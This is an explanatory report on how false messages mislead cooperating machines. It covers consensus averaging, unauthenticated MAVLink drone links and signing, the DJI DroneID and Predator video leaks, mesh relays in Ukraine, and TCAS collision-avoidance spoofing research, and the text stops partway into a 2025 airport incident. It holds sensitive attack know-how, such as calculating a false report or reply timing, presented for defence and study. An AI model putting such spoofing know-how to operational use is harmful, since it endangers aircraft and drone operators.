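# How False Messages Mislead Cooperating Machines: Drone Swarms, Sensor Networks and Compromised IoT Devices

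## How cooperating machines use each other's messages, and how those messages become false

A cooperative multi-agent system is a group of machines or programs that use each other's messages to carry out a shared task. Each member, such as a drone, a car or a networked thermostat, is an agent that senses, decides and acts on its own. A message is anything one agent sends that another uses to make a decision, such as a position, a meter reading, a warning of ice on the road, an object detected in a camera image, or a vector of numbers that one neural network has learned to send to another.

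Agents share messages because each senses only a small part of its surroundings. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) describes how connected cars broadcast their position, heading and speed, typically over 100 to 500 metres. Cars that exchange this information can follow each other at distances that would otherwise risk a collision. However, a car in perfect working order may brake, or fail to brake, because another machine's message was false. The problem takes a different form in each of eight settings: the radio links of drones, the collision-avoidance system of airliners, drone swarms with one misled member, sensor networks that average their readings, the meters of power grids, hijacked devices in homes and buildings, cars that share sensor data, and AI agents that exchange learned messages.

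### The loop: sense, send, combine, act

Most of these systems run the same loop. An agent measures something, sends the measurement (or a conclusion drawn from it) to the others, combines their messages with its own measurement, and acts on the result. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this loop as a story about generals camped around an enemy city. Each general observes the enemy, reports to the others by messenger, and applies a fixed rule that turns all the reports into one plan.

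False messages do their damage when a machine combines the messages it receives, which is easiest to see when it averages them. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) mentions an agent that moves according to the average of the GPS coordinates it receives, and an attacker who sends extreme coordinates to shift that average.

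Suppose a drone steers to the average of five reported positions, in metres east of the launch point: 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102. The average is 100. If the last report is replaced with a false value of 602, the average rises to 200 and the drone flies 100 metres too far east, even though the other four reports are correct.

In general, with $n$ reports, an error of $d$ in one of them moves the average by $d/n$. An attacker who wants the average to land on a target $T$ has to report

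$$x = nT - S,$$

where $S$ is the sum of the other reports. To send the drone to 300, the false report must be $5 \times 300 - 398 = 1{,}102$. A larger group helps less than one might hope. With fifty reports the attacker needs an error of 5,000 metres instead of 500 to get the same 100-metre shift, but plain averaging sets no limit on the size of a report (a receiver that discards the most extreme reports first is much harder to move).

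The error grows when the agents repeat the averaging to settle on a common value, a process engineers call consensus. If four of the five drones average all five values each round while the fifth always sends 602, the four reach 200 after one round, 280 after two and about 345 after three. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so after twenty rounds all four are within 6 metres of 602. *Resilience for Distributed Consensus with Constraints* (2022) cites the general result that a single misbehaving agent can lead the others to any value it chooses.

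Other systems combine messages by majority vote or feed them into a neural network, and some hardly combine them at all. In a platoon, a tight line of cars, one false report that a car is braking can make the others brake at once, and van der Heijden and colleagues note that in the worst case this reaction causes a collision.

### Three places where a message becomes false

The report of 602 can originate on the link between two agents, in the device that sends it, or in the sensor that supplies the device with data. The usual protections are encryption, which makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key, and authentication, which checks cryptographically who sent a message and whether anyone altered it. How much they help depends on where the report originated.

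| Place | What goes wrong | What the attacker needs | Does encryption stop it? | Does authentication stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Eavesdropping | A receiver within range | Yes, if it is sound | No |
| Link | Jamming | A transmitter within range | No | No |
| Link | Replay | A receiver and a transmitter | No | Only with a time stamp or sequence number |
| Link | Alteration | A way to intercept the message and pass on a changed one | Not reliably | Yes |
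| Link | Forgery | A transmitter and knowledge of the message format | Not reliably | Yes, while the keys stay secret |
| Sending device | Hijacking | Control of a member's software, or its keys | No | No |
| Sensor | Deception | A way to reach the sensor with sound, light or radio waves | No | No |
| Sensor | Malfunction | No attacker involved | No | No |

Eavesdropping shows an attacker which message matters and what a false one should contain, though it falsifies nothing itself. In the drone example, an attacker who has overheard the four honest reports knows that they add up to 398 and can calculate the 1,102 that brings the drone to 300. Without those reports, the attacker can still push the drone eastward but has to guess where it will end up. Radio makes listening easy because the sender broadcasts to everyone within range, and van der Heijden and colleagues point out that nobody can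 detect the eavesdropping. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading the messages, but designers don't always want it. Connected cars, for example, send most of their messages unencrypted because every vehicle nearby needs to read them.

Jamming can also change the result without creating false content. The attacker transmits noise, which requires only the public specification of the radio channel, and messages fail to arrive. If noise blocks the reports of 98 and 99, the false 602 counts for a third of the average instead of a fifth, and the drone steers to 268 instead of 200. Cryptography doesn't help, because the noise destroys the signal before the receiver can decrypt or check anything.

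In a replay attack, the attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a guide for writers of internet standards, stress that the attacker need not understand the message, which may well be encrypted. Its signature is still valid because the real sender produced it, but its content is out of date. It may, for example, give a position that was correct a minute ago. The standard defence is to put a time stamp or a running number inside the signed part, so that the receiver can reject old copies.

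Authentication deals with both altered and forged messages. Without it, a receiver cannot tell whether a message that names drone 5 as its sender came from drone 5. Spoofing means producing a signal that the receiver takes for a genuine one. It doesn't always require listening, since some attacks work even if the attacker never receives the replies to the forged messages. Encryption alone is not enough protection. Rescorla and Korver describe attacks that cut up and recombine encrypted messages without decrypting them, and they advise always adding authentication to encryption. Altering a message sent by radio is also difficult in practice, because the attacker must suppress the original while sending the changed copy. Van der Heijden and colleagues observe that someone who tries to receive and jam a message at the same time risks another receiver picking up the original.

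An attacker can hijack a member by taking over its software, or by copying its keys and sending messages from somewhere else. This is a realistic worry with cars, because they stay on the road for many years and an attacker may own one. Sun and colleagues name IoT devices (the "internet of things": thermostats, cameras and other everyday objects with a network connection) as another way in, since these usually lack sufficient protection. Encryption and authentication don't prevent the deception, because the attacker changes the message before the device encrypts it and signs it with its genuine key. Rescorla and Korver leave this case out of their standard threat model, which assumes that the attacker controls almost the whole network but that the machines at both ends are not compromised. The assumption about the machines seems hard to maintain for a swarm of drones or a street full of cars.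 When one of the machines is compromised, Rescorla and Korver write, protection is "extraordinarily difficult", though a careful design can limit the damage.

The last place where data can become false is the sensor, before any message exists. A pressure sensor has a diaphragm that bends under pressure from any source, and a transducer that turns the bending into an electrical signal. According to *Sensor Security* (2022), attacks at this point all work because the sensor responds to a fake physical signal just as it does to a legitimate one, and the controller accepts the result. The attacker has to get sound, light or electromagnetic waves to the sensor but usually doesn't have to touch it. A crude example is aiming a laser pointer at a car's camera. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) explains that cryptography can't prevent these attacks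 because it protects data that passes between digital components. The false value arises earlier, in the analogue part of the circuit, and "there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself".

Sensors can go wrong without an attacker. Van der Heijden and colleagues give the example of a defective heat sensor that makes its vehicle broadcast a temperature of −50 degrees. Ordinary GPS error also produces false positions every day. In both cases, the receiver gets a well-formed message from a legitimate member.

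### Outsiders, insiders and Byzantine faults

An outsider is an attacker who can reach the communication link but has no member's keys or identity. An insider is a member with a valid identity that sends false messages, usually because someone has hijacked it. The terms refer to access, not physical location. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an inside attack as one by an entity that is authorised to use a system but uses it in a way that whoever granted the authorisation did not approve. Deceived sensors fit this division badly. Someone who deceives a sensor with a laser pointer is an outsider, but the resulting message comes from a real member and carries its valid signature, so to the receiver it looks exactly like an insider's message.

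For that reason, it is often more useful to classify faults by what the faulty member may do than by who is behind them. In a Byzantine fault, a member may send anything, including different values to different receivers. This covers both hijacked and broken drones. The term comes from a problem described by Lamport and colleagues, in which some of a group of Byzantine generals are traitors.

A hijacked machine can also send different values to different receivers. In the earlier example, four drones report 98, 99, 100 and 101. If the hijacked fifth sends 602 to two of them and −398 to the other two, the first pair calculates an average of 200 and the second pair an average of 0. The two pairs now disagree, although all four drones applied the same rule correctly. This is harder on a shared radio channel, because every machine within range receives the same transmission, but many networks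 pass messages along separate connections.

Lamport and colleagues show that receivers cannot always resolve conflicting orders by comparing messages when there are only three parties and one may be a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant receives the order "attack" from the commander, and a second lieutenant reports that his own order was "retreat". The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave two different orders. With unsigned messages, agreement among the loyal generals is possible only if more than two-thirds of all generals are loyal, so coping with one traitor takes four generals and coping with two takes seven. With unforgeable signatures, the second lieutenant can no longer misquote the commander, and a solution exists for any number of traitors.

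### Authentic and true are different things

Signatures keep outsiders from forging messages and insiders from misquoting each other. But a correctly signed message can still be false, and most of the difficult cases arise from this.

Shirey defines authentication as verifying a claim that an entity has a certain attribute, most often its identity. A sender presents the claim ("this comes from drone 5") and evidence for it, such as a value that only drone 5's secret key could have produced. If the check succeeds, the receiver knows that someone with that key signed exactly this message. The check does not test whether the message is true, so a signed report of "position 602" passes even if the drone is at position 102.

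Van der Heijden and colleagues explain that locking the signing key in a tamper-resistant chip keeps an attacker from copying it, but doesn't prevent signed false messages. The chip signs whatever the device's software sends it, so an attacker who changes the software still gets valid signatures. Running all the software on protected hardware would address this, but it costs more and slows updates. Even then, an attacker with physical access could tamper with a sensor or feed false readings into the wiring between the sensors and the computer, and the unaltered software would put those readings into correctly signed messages. The researchers conclude that designers have to expect such messages in the network.

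Receivers can all agree on a value that is false. Lamport and colleagues note that if a radar is faulty, their solution can at best ensure that all computers use the same value from it, and that value may be meaningless. They advise having several separate radars.

That advice is an early form of the cross-check, which means comparing a message with other agents' messages, the receiver's own sensors or physical limits before acting on it. A drone that reported 102 one second ago can't be at 602 now, so a receiver that knows how fast drones fly can reject the report. But a hijacked drone whose reported position moves east by five metres a second would pass that test and reach 602 in 100 seconds. Only another observer or the receiver's own sensors would reveal the error. The receiver can also judge its neighbours over time. Akgün, Aydın and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus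 under Random Dynamic Attacks*, study agents that get uncertain evidence about which neighbours to trust while they are already averaging. They prove that the chance of misjudging a neighbour shrinks and that the agents still converge, though possibly on a different value than they would have reached without the attackers. This is presumably because some false values get into the average early on.

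Cross-checks like these work best against extreme values. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a trained model gives a wrong output, and its values need not be extreme. When the receiver is a neural network, a small change to a message may alter the receiver's action more than a large one would. The attacker can make the change in any of the three places. Sun and colleagues, whose defence assumes that fewer than half of the messages are false, add that false messages of this general sort can look normal. They also say that the agents whose messages are attacked keep behaving normally, so it is hard to find out afterwards which of them to distrust.

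## Drone radio links: listening in and forging commands

A remotely piloted drone receives commands by radio, and anyone within range who has a suitable transmitter can send on the same channel. Whether the drone follows a stranger's commands depends on what its software checks first. PX4 and ArduPilot are open-source autopilots, the software that keeps a drone stable and flies it along its route. Both exchange messages in a format called MAVLink, and neither checks who sent a message unless someone turns on an optional protection.

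### What MAVLink messages carry

Lorenz Meier released MAVLink in early 2009 as a compact format for drones, which often have slow radios and little memory. MAVLink allows up to 255 vehicles, ground stations and other systems on one network. Much of the traffic is telemetry, in which the drone reports its position, tilt and other readings to everyone listening. According to MAVLink's *Protocol Overview*, the drone does not address these reports to a specific recipient, because a ground station, an onboard computer and a cloud service may all need the same data. Senders do address commands, flight settings and missions (the routes a drone will fly) to a specific recipient, and repeat them until they arrive.

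Each message also contains the sender's identification number and a checksum, but neither proves who sent it. The sender fills in the identification number, so a forger can enter the ground station's. The checksum is a number calculated from the message so that the receiver can detect damage from radio noise. The calculation involves no secret, so a forger can also produce a valid checksum.

On an unprotected link, a drone can't tell its own ground station from an intruder. According to PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, an intruder can upload a new mission, change any flight setting, delete files or crash the drone. Even without sending a command, an intruder can set off an emergency landing by forging a battery report, which the autopilot treats as genuine.

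PX4's developers deliberately left authentication off by default to make development and testing easier. With it on, any new device connected to a test drone, such as a camera, would need a key before it could work. Message size probably mattered too. A MAVLink 2 message has 12 bytes of overhead, and a signature adds another 13, which takes up significant capacity on a slow radio link. Some equipment can't sign messages at all, because MAVLink 1 has no provision for signing and several software libraries for MAVLink 2 don't support it. PX4's developers leave securing the link to the companies that build drones around their software.

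*RFC: Towards secure MAVLink* (Meier, 2013) asked for comments on a draft by Nikos Karapanos that would have added authentication and encryption. Meier cared most about authentication, so that a drone would accept commands only from its own ground station, and he wanted a method the average autopilot could run. He thought public-key cryptography, in which each device has its own private key, was probably too demanding for such hardware. MAVLink 2 instead signs messages with a shared key, which matters when someone captures a drone.

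### The CISA advisory of March 2026

The open default received a vulnerability number, CVE-2026-1579, on 31 March 2026. According to CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, when signing is off, anyone with access to a drone's MAVLink interface can send it any message, including messages that open a command line on its computer. Dolev Aviv of the company Cyviation reported the problem. CISA rated its severity 9.8 out of 10 on a common scale and 9.3 on the newer version. NVD's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, repeats the 9.3 and gives no independent assessment.

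These scores measure how easily an attacker who can reach the interface could exploit the weakness and how much harm would follow, not how many drones are exposed. To reach the interface, an attacker has to be within radio range, or get onto the network if the drone's messages travel over one. CISA had no reports of public exploitation aimed at this vulnerability.

The advisory names only one version of PX4, v1.16.0, in a build labelled SITL ("software in the loop"), which runs the autopilot in a simulator instead of on a drone. MITRE's *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026), the official catalogue record, lists every other version as unaffected by default. The problem is very unlikely to be limited to that version, since PX4's own guide describes the lack of authentication as the default for all MAVLink messages. Presumably the record names the version that Aviv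 tested. The remedy is to switch on signing for every link except USB, and CISA lists no corrected version to install.

### How signing works

The drone and the ground station both store the same secret key, 32 bytes long. For each message, the sender feeds the key and the message into SHA-256, a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a number of fixed length. If even one bit of the data changes, the result changes unpredictably. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* defines the signature as

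$$\text{signature} = \text{first 48 bits of SHA-256}(K \,\|\, \text{header} \,\|\, \text{content} \,\|\, \text{checksum} \,\|\, \text{link number} \,\|\, \text{time stamp}),$$

where $K$ is the key and $\|$ means that one piece of data follows another. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the message if the result differs. The header holds the sender's number, and the content of a command names the drone it is meant for. Because the calculation covers both, nobody without the key can change the sender's number or redirect a command to a different drone.

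Forty-eight bits is short for a cryptographic check, which saves space in each radio message. A random guess has a one in $2^{48}$ chance of being right, or about one in 281 trillion. At a thousand guesses a second, a forger would need about 9,000 years on average to get one message accepted.

The time stamp stops replay. Suppose an attacker records a signed order to land at 12:00:00 and sends it again at 12:00:30. The drone has already accepted a message from the ground station stamped 12:00:29, so it discards the older order. The attacker can't update the time stamp because the signature covers it. The drone compares time stamps separately for each sender and each link, since a message sent over a slow radio may arrive after a later one sent over Wi-Fi. MAVLink's developers point out that the link number in the signed part also keeps an attacker from replaying an order from one link on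 another. When the drone has no earlier message to compare with, it accepts a time stamp up to one minute behind its own clock.

That last rule works only if the drone's clock is right. MAVLink's developers advise storing the time at least once a minute, but according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, PX4 saves it only when someone installs a key or shuts the drone down properly, and most operators pull out the battery instead. A drone that restarts with an old time and no other clock could presumably accept a recording of old messages until GPS or a newer signed message corrects the time.

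Signing also leaves messages readable. It adds a signature to the end of each message without changing the rest, so an eavesdropper can still follow the drone's position, orders and planned route. ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing* states that the drone ignores unsigned commands but still sends telemetry to ground stations that don't have the key.

The MAVLink message format has no encryption of its own. In the forum thread *MAVLInk encryption*, one of its maintainers said that the team lacks the expertise to build encryption, check somebody else's version, or maintain it and respond to security advisories. He added that methods developed for the internet tend to fail on slower radio links. The maintainers therefore leave encryption to the radio or to the network that carries the messages. PX4's developers recommend an encrypted link wherever one is available. If the link uses authenticated encryption,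 it protects against both eavesdropping and forgery, and MAVLink signing becomes optional.

PX4 was slow to adopt message signing. In an undated forum thread, *Message Signing In PX4*, John noted that the project had merged none of the earlier proposals, including one open since 2021. PX4 now includes signing. The protocol was audited when its designers drafted it, but nobody has audited PX4's code for it.

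### A captured drone holds the shared key

Any device with the shared key can sign a message in the name of any other, so a valid signature shows only that the sender has the key. PX4 keeps the key on a removable memory card, where anyone holding the drone can read it. An attacker who recovers a crashed drone can send signed orders to every other drone with the same key, and those orders will look as if they came from the ground station.

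Lamport and colleagues' solution for any number of traitorous generals doesn't work for such a group because it requires signatures that a traitor can't forge. A hijacked drone with the shared key can forge the ground station's signature.

An operator can limit the damage from a captured drone by giving each drone a different key, if each one talks only to the ground station, over its own link. MAVLink's standard C and Python libraries support one key per link. Drones that talk directly to each other need a shared key, so an attacker gains more from capturing one when the drones cooperate more.

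PX4 blocks changes to the key while a drone is armed, meaning that its motors are ready to run. This prevents an attacker who has obtained the key from changing it in flight and locking out the operator, but the operator can't change it in flight either. If one drone in a group comes down in hostile territory, the others have to land before they can receive a new key. Karapanos assumed in 2013 that anyone who gets hold of the hardware can extract the keys fairly easily, and that the whole group then needs new ones.

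### What eavesdroppers learned: Predator video and DJI's DroneID

In December 2009, the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq were watching live video from US Predator drones. They used ordinary commercial software that cost $26, according to the opening of the story, reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009). The video link to the ground was unencrypted. US forces discovered the practice when they found recordings on a militant's laptop. The French news agency AFP, in *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009), dates the find to July 2009, but *Drone TV* (2009) quotes a passage from the Wall Street Journal story that dates a laptop find to December 2008, so there may have been more than one.

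The militants saw the drone's video, from which they could learn whether US forces were watching a particular place, but they couldn't steer the drones. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said there were no reports of operational damage. That is weak reassurance, since it would be hard to notice that someone had left a house because he saw it in the video.

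US officials had known about the open link since the 1990s campaign in Bosnia but assumed that local adversaries wouldn't know how to exploit it. *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (De Luce, 2009) reported that senior officers dismissed the risk again in 2004. The security expert Bruce Schneier was more sympathetic to the military. In *Intercepting Predator Video*, he argued that managing the keys was the hard part of encrypting the video. Many coalition troops on the ground watched the same video, and each unit would have needed a key.

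An anonymous defence official told reporters in December 2009 that the military had taken care of the problem. This was premature, because the Air Force expected encrypting Predator and Reaper video to take until at least 2014. In 2012, Stars and Stripes' *Majority of US drones still openly broadcasting secret video* cited a Wired report that more than half of these aircraft still sent unencrypted video. According to *UAV video remains free to download* (2012), weight was the main obstacle, because fitting an encryption box often meant removing other equipment. Both articles predate the 2014 deadline, so they don't show whether the Air Force met it.

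The second case involves small camera drones made by DJI, which had 94 percent of the consumer market in 2021. The drones broadcast their own position and their pilot's in a signal called DroneID, which police and airport operators can pick up with a receiver that DJI sells. In April 2022 DJI told the news site The Verge that the signal was encrypted, but the security researcher Kevin Finisterre then showed that one model sent it in plain text. *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* (2022) confirmed through tests that the signal was unencrypted on both of DJI's radio systems.

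In *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered the undocumented DroneID signal and built a receiver from standard parts. The drones they tested sent a DroneID message every 0.64 seconds. The receiver decoded about 37 percent of these correctly, giving a new position roughly every two seconds. A single message was enough to locate the drone, its take-off point and its pilot. The prototype worked only within about 10 metres, but the team had not tried to optimise its range. In a war zone, revealing the pilot's position puts the pilot in danger. Schiller and colleagues mention that both soldiers and civilians have used such drones to track enemy forces and direct artillery.

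They also found that the broadcast can give a false position for the pilot. The drone gets this position from the smartphone attached to the remote control, and when the researchers gave the phone a false location, the drone broadcast it. In one example, the drone was flying near Bochum in Germany while the broadcast put its pilot about 900 kilometres to the south. The radio link has a range of about 15 kilometres, so comparing the two positions would have exposed the false one, but DroneID had no such check. Even with one, a pilot could still fake a location a few streets away. Authentication wouldn't help, because the false location enters the system before the drone creates the message.

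DJI has since withdrawn its claim about encryption and fixed the 16 security flaws that the researchers reported. An attacker could exploit 14 of them through the pilot's smartphone and crash a drone in flight. DJI says the link that carries the pilot's commands is encrypted, but encryption can't stop an attack that comes from the pilot's own equipment. Regulators were drafting rules at the time that would require drones to broadcast their position in open formats so that others could read it. Such rules would do little to help pilots who want to keep their position secret.

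### Relays in Ukraine and the step to a swarm

In all these cases, the drone is controlled by a human pilot or a ground station and hardly uses messages from other drones. MAVLink mainly carries data from drones to the ground and commands back. Russian attack drones over Ukraine, however, also relay messages for one another. Kyiv Independent's *'Very difficult to defeat'* (2026) describes their mesh radios, which form a network in which any radio can forward data for the others. The pilot's commands travel from a ground station through several drones to the attacking drone, and its video returns the same way. Russian forces turned to this method after SpaceX blocked their unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals in February 2026.

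On 29 September, Russia released footage of a drone strike on a Kyiv business centre. A second drone circled at an altitude of almost three kilometres. According to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, it relayed the signal for the attacking drone and filmed the attack. One analysis puts the reach of a chain of relay drones at 150 to 175 kilometres from the last ground station. Michael Bohnert of the research organisation RAND estimates that relaying lets a pilot operate drones two to four times further away than a direct link. Each relay adds delay and reduces the amount of data that gets through, which makes live control harder and limits how long the chain can be.

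The network is also harder to jam. If noise blocks one link, the radios try another path, and they switch frequencies together so that a jammer has to cover a wider band. Bohnert notes that drones become easier to jam when they spread out to gain range.

A relay forwards commands and video without acting on their contents. If the pilot and the attack drone authenticate each other's messages, a hijacked relay can delay or drop them but can't alter them unnoticed. Routing is more exposed because radios in a mesh typically choose a path based on the connections their neighbours report. A hijacked radio could attract traffic by reporting connections it doesn't have, then discard that traffic.

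Yurii Humenchuk, who heads the defence company Trident Group, warns against confusing such a network with a swarm. In an interview with the Ukrainian news channel 24 Канал, *Рої дронів в небі над Україною*, he described mesh as a way of organising communication that extends range and resists jamming. In a true swarm, by his definition, the drones would decide among themselves which of them scouts, which attacks and which provides cover, without an operator. He expects fully autonomous swarms in three to five years. He said developers can already build a drone that ranks targets on its own, based on their value, the angle of attack and any damage they already have. Each drone in a group makes this choice separately, so a false message between them would do less harm than in a swarm, where one drone's report could change what all the others do.

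Drones do, however, already act on one kind of message from other aircraft. The PX4 autopilot can avoid collisions using the positions of nearby aircraft and collision warnings from an onboard traffic receiver. These receivers generally can't sign their messages, so PX4 accepts them unsigned, but only on a link that the operator has set up for such a receiver. Otherwise, anyone with access to any link could report phantom aircraft to the drone. The restriction protects the connection between the receiver and the autopilot, but it doesn't verify that the broadcasts the receiver picks up come from real aircraft.

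## False aircraft in the airliner collision-avoidance system

Airliners also use radio messages from other aircraft to avoid collisions, and as with MAVLink's default settings, the receiver doesn't check who sent them. The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) came into use in the 1980s and is compulsory on almost every commercial aircraft. It works independently of air traffic control, so it can still prevent a collision when a controller makes a mistake. For decades, the main obstacle to deceiving TCAS was that it measures another aircraft's distance by how long its reply takes to arrive.

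### How TCAS warns pilots and coordinates two aircraft

Every airliner carries a transponder, a radio that automatically replies to queries from radar stations and other aircraft. The collision-avoidance system, TCAS, listens for the identity signals that nearby transponders send out unprompted, then sends each of these aircraft a query at regular intervals. The reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS itself measures the distance and the direction the reply comes from, though the direction can be wrong by as much as 27 degrees.

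TCAS uses these measurements to estimate how soon the two aircraft could meet, and it warns the pilots in two stages. A traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") alerts them to the other aircraft without ordering a manoeuvre. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory orders a vertical manoeuvre, such as a climb or descent.

*On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) lists the alert thresholds, which depend on altitude. Between 1,000 and 2,350 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory about 25 seconds before the predicted closest approach and a resolution advisory about 15 seconds before it. If two aircraft at similar altitudes are closing at 200 metres per second, they are roughly 5 kilometres apart at the first advisory and 3 kilometres apart at the second. In the same altitude range, another aircraft within about 370 metres can trigger a resolution advisory even if it is hardly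 getting closer. Below 1,000 feet, TCAS gives only traffic advisories.

Pilots must follow a resolution advisory at once, even if a controller has told them to do the opposite. The collision of a Tupolev and a Boeing near Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002 shows why. It happened after the Tupolev's crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS advisory to climb. Some newer airliners carry out the advised manoeuvre automatically.

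Two aircraft that both climb can still collide, so their TCAS units coordinate by radio. If the first aircraft's unit selects a climb, it sends the second aircraft a message not to climb, and the second aircraft's unit orders a descent. If the two units' selections conflict, a fixed rule based on the aircraft's addresses determines which unit reverses its selection. Each address is a 24-bit number, unique worldwide, that every modern (Mode S) transponder includes in its messages.

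Some aircraft have only an older transponder, which replies to a Mode C interrogation from TCAS with an altitude in steps of 100 feet. It sends no address and can't take part in the coordination, so TCAS chooses a manoeuvre on its own. It orders a descent if the other aircraft is above and a climb if it is below. This is safer than ignoring such aircraft, but someone who can imitate a Mode C reply can influence the airliner's manoeuvre through the altitude they send.

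### Deriving distance from the delay of a reply

Suppose the other aircraft is at distance $R$. The question takes $R/c$ to reach it, where $c$ is the speed of light. The transponder waits for a fixed time $t_0$ before answering, and the answer takes another $R/c$ to come back. The total delay $\Delta T$ is therefore

$$\Delta T = \frac{2R}{c} + t_0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R = \frac{c}{2}\,(\Delta T - t_0).$$

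Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond. Since the signal covers the distance twice, each microsecond of delay corresponds to about 150 metres of range.

Modern transponders wait 128 microseconds before answering an interrogation. If a transponder is 3 kilometres away, the signals spend 20 microseconds travelling, and the answer arrives after 148 microseconds. An attacker on the ground, also 3 kilometres away, who wants to appear to be an aircraft at 300 metres needs the answer to arrive after 130 microseconds. The signals still spend 20 microseconds travelling, so the attacker has to start answering after 110 microseconds instead of 128. In general, an answer sent $\tau$ too early makes the sender appear closer by $c\tau/2$. To appear farther away, the attacker only has to wait longer.

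In those 110 microseconds, the attacker's equipment has to receive the question, decode it, prepare the right answer and start sending it. Programs on ordinary computers usually take much longer. The equipment also has to do this repeatedly, with timing errors well below a microsecond, for as long as the attack lasts. Before 2024, researchers who tried this on a real TCAS unit answered far too late, and others attacked only simulated systems.

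The measurement never fully ruled out false aircraft, because its protection depended on attackers having slow equipment. A genuine transponder has 128 microseconds to prepare its answer, and an attacker with faster equipment can reply sooner and so appear closer than it is. An attacker that needed no processing time could appear 19.2 kilometres closer.

### The first working attack and CISA's advisory

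Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues were the first to produce false aircraft on a certified TCAS unit. They installed the unit and its cockpit display in a laboratory, with the antennas in a shielded cage so that no signals could reach real aircraft. Their equipment almost always answered on time when given 100 microseconds. That left 28 of the 128 microseconds for the signals to travel, so an attacker could be up to 28 × 150 = 4,200 metres from an airliner and still make a false aircraft appear at zero distance from it. The researchers calculated this range from the timing and did not test the attack over that distance.

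In 25 runs of one experiment, a false aircraft approached from 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres) at 100 knots. The median error in its displayed distance was about 125 metres. TCAS gave a traffic advisory when the false aircraft appeared to be about 1,500 metres away and a resolution advisory at about 800 metres. In 200 runs of another experiment, the false aircraft stayed at a fixed, very short distance, and the resolution advisory took up to 20 seconds to appear.

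An airliner at cruising speed covers 4.2 kilometres in about 16 seconds. Longo and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have roughly an 80 percent chance of causing a resolution advisory in that time. Aircraft approaching an airport are more exposed because they fly more slowly. At 80 metres per second, an aircraft takes more than 50 seconds to cover the same distance.

The attacker can't fake the false aircraft's direction, since its replies come from wherever the transmitting antenna is. This hardly protects the airliner, because TCAS gives only vertical instructions. The attacker can also present the false aircraft as having TCAS and take part in the coordination, using the messages that normally keep two aircraft apart to steer the airliner towards a climb or a descent.

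Another attack in the same study suppresses resolution advisories instead of causing them. Ground stations can lower the sensitivity of an aircraft's TCAS to reduce unnecessary warnings, for example during parallel approaches. TCAS doesn't check whether the command comes from a real ground station. In the laboratory, the unit accepted the false command immediately every time and then gave only traffic advisories. This attack requires no precise timing and little expertise. It may well be the more worrying of the two because it leaves the crew without instructions in a real emergency, although the cockpit display does show the change.

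Attacking an airliner in flight would be harder than attacking a unit in a cage. The attacker would have to separate the airliner's signals from others on the same frequency, transmit with enough power, and know the airliner's position and movements precisely. The equipment manufacturers who replied to the researchers accepted the findings but saw nothing to fix in their products, because every device that follows the TCAS standard has the same weaknesses.

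CISA's (2025) advisory *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, released on 21 January 2025, rates the severity of the false-aircraft weakness at 6.1 out of 10, compared with 9.8 for the missing authentication in PX4. The second weakness, which allows an attacker to suppress resolution advisories, is rated 8.2, partly because it is easier to exploit. Airlines can prevent suppression by installing a newer transponder or ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, but CISA knew of no remedy for false aircraft. It judged that both weaknesses could be exploited in a laboratory but were "unlikely to be exploited outside of a lab setting".

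### How pilots responded to attacks in a simulator

False advisories do harm mainly through the way crews react to them. In *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues tested how 30 qualified Airbus A320 pilots responded in a flight simulator to attacks on TCAS, the ground-proximity warning system and the radio signals that guide an aircraft to the runway. The attacks led to avoidance manoeuvres, abandoned landings and diversions to other airports. They also increased the pilots' workload and made them distrust the affected system.

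Across all the attacks, the pilots switched off the affected system in 38 percent of cases. This is an understandable response to repeated false warnings. But a crew that switches off TCAS loses its last automatic protection against a real collision, so an attacker could endanger an aircraft without causing a dangerous manoeuvre. Of the 30 pilots, 28 thought simulator training for such attacks could be valuable.

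Smith and colleagues also simulated attacks on ACAS X. According to Longo and colleagues, between 44 and 79 percent of these attacks succeeded, and they moved the aircraft an average of 590 feet off its path. This matters most near busy airports, where aircraft waiting to land circle above one another, usually 1,000 feet apart. An aircraft that descends 590 feet could come close enough to the one below to trigger a genuine advisory.

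### Three hours of alerts at Reagan National Airport

Shortly after 6 a.m. local time on 1 March 2025, less than six weeks after CISA's assessment, pilots approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport began to receive warnings about an aircraft that nobody could see. The warnings continued for three hours. *Unknown Target*, by Longo, Ratto and colleagues, reconstructs the events from recordings of the pilots' radio conversations and from data broadcast by their aircraft.

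An airliner that receives a resolution advisory automatically broadcasts a message about it. If TCAS has classified the other aircraft as one with an older transponder, the message includes that aircraft's apparent altitude, distance and direction. The researchers found 110 of these messages from only eight airliners, because an aircraft sends more than one during an encounter.

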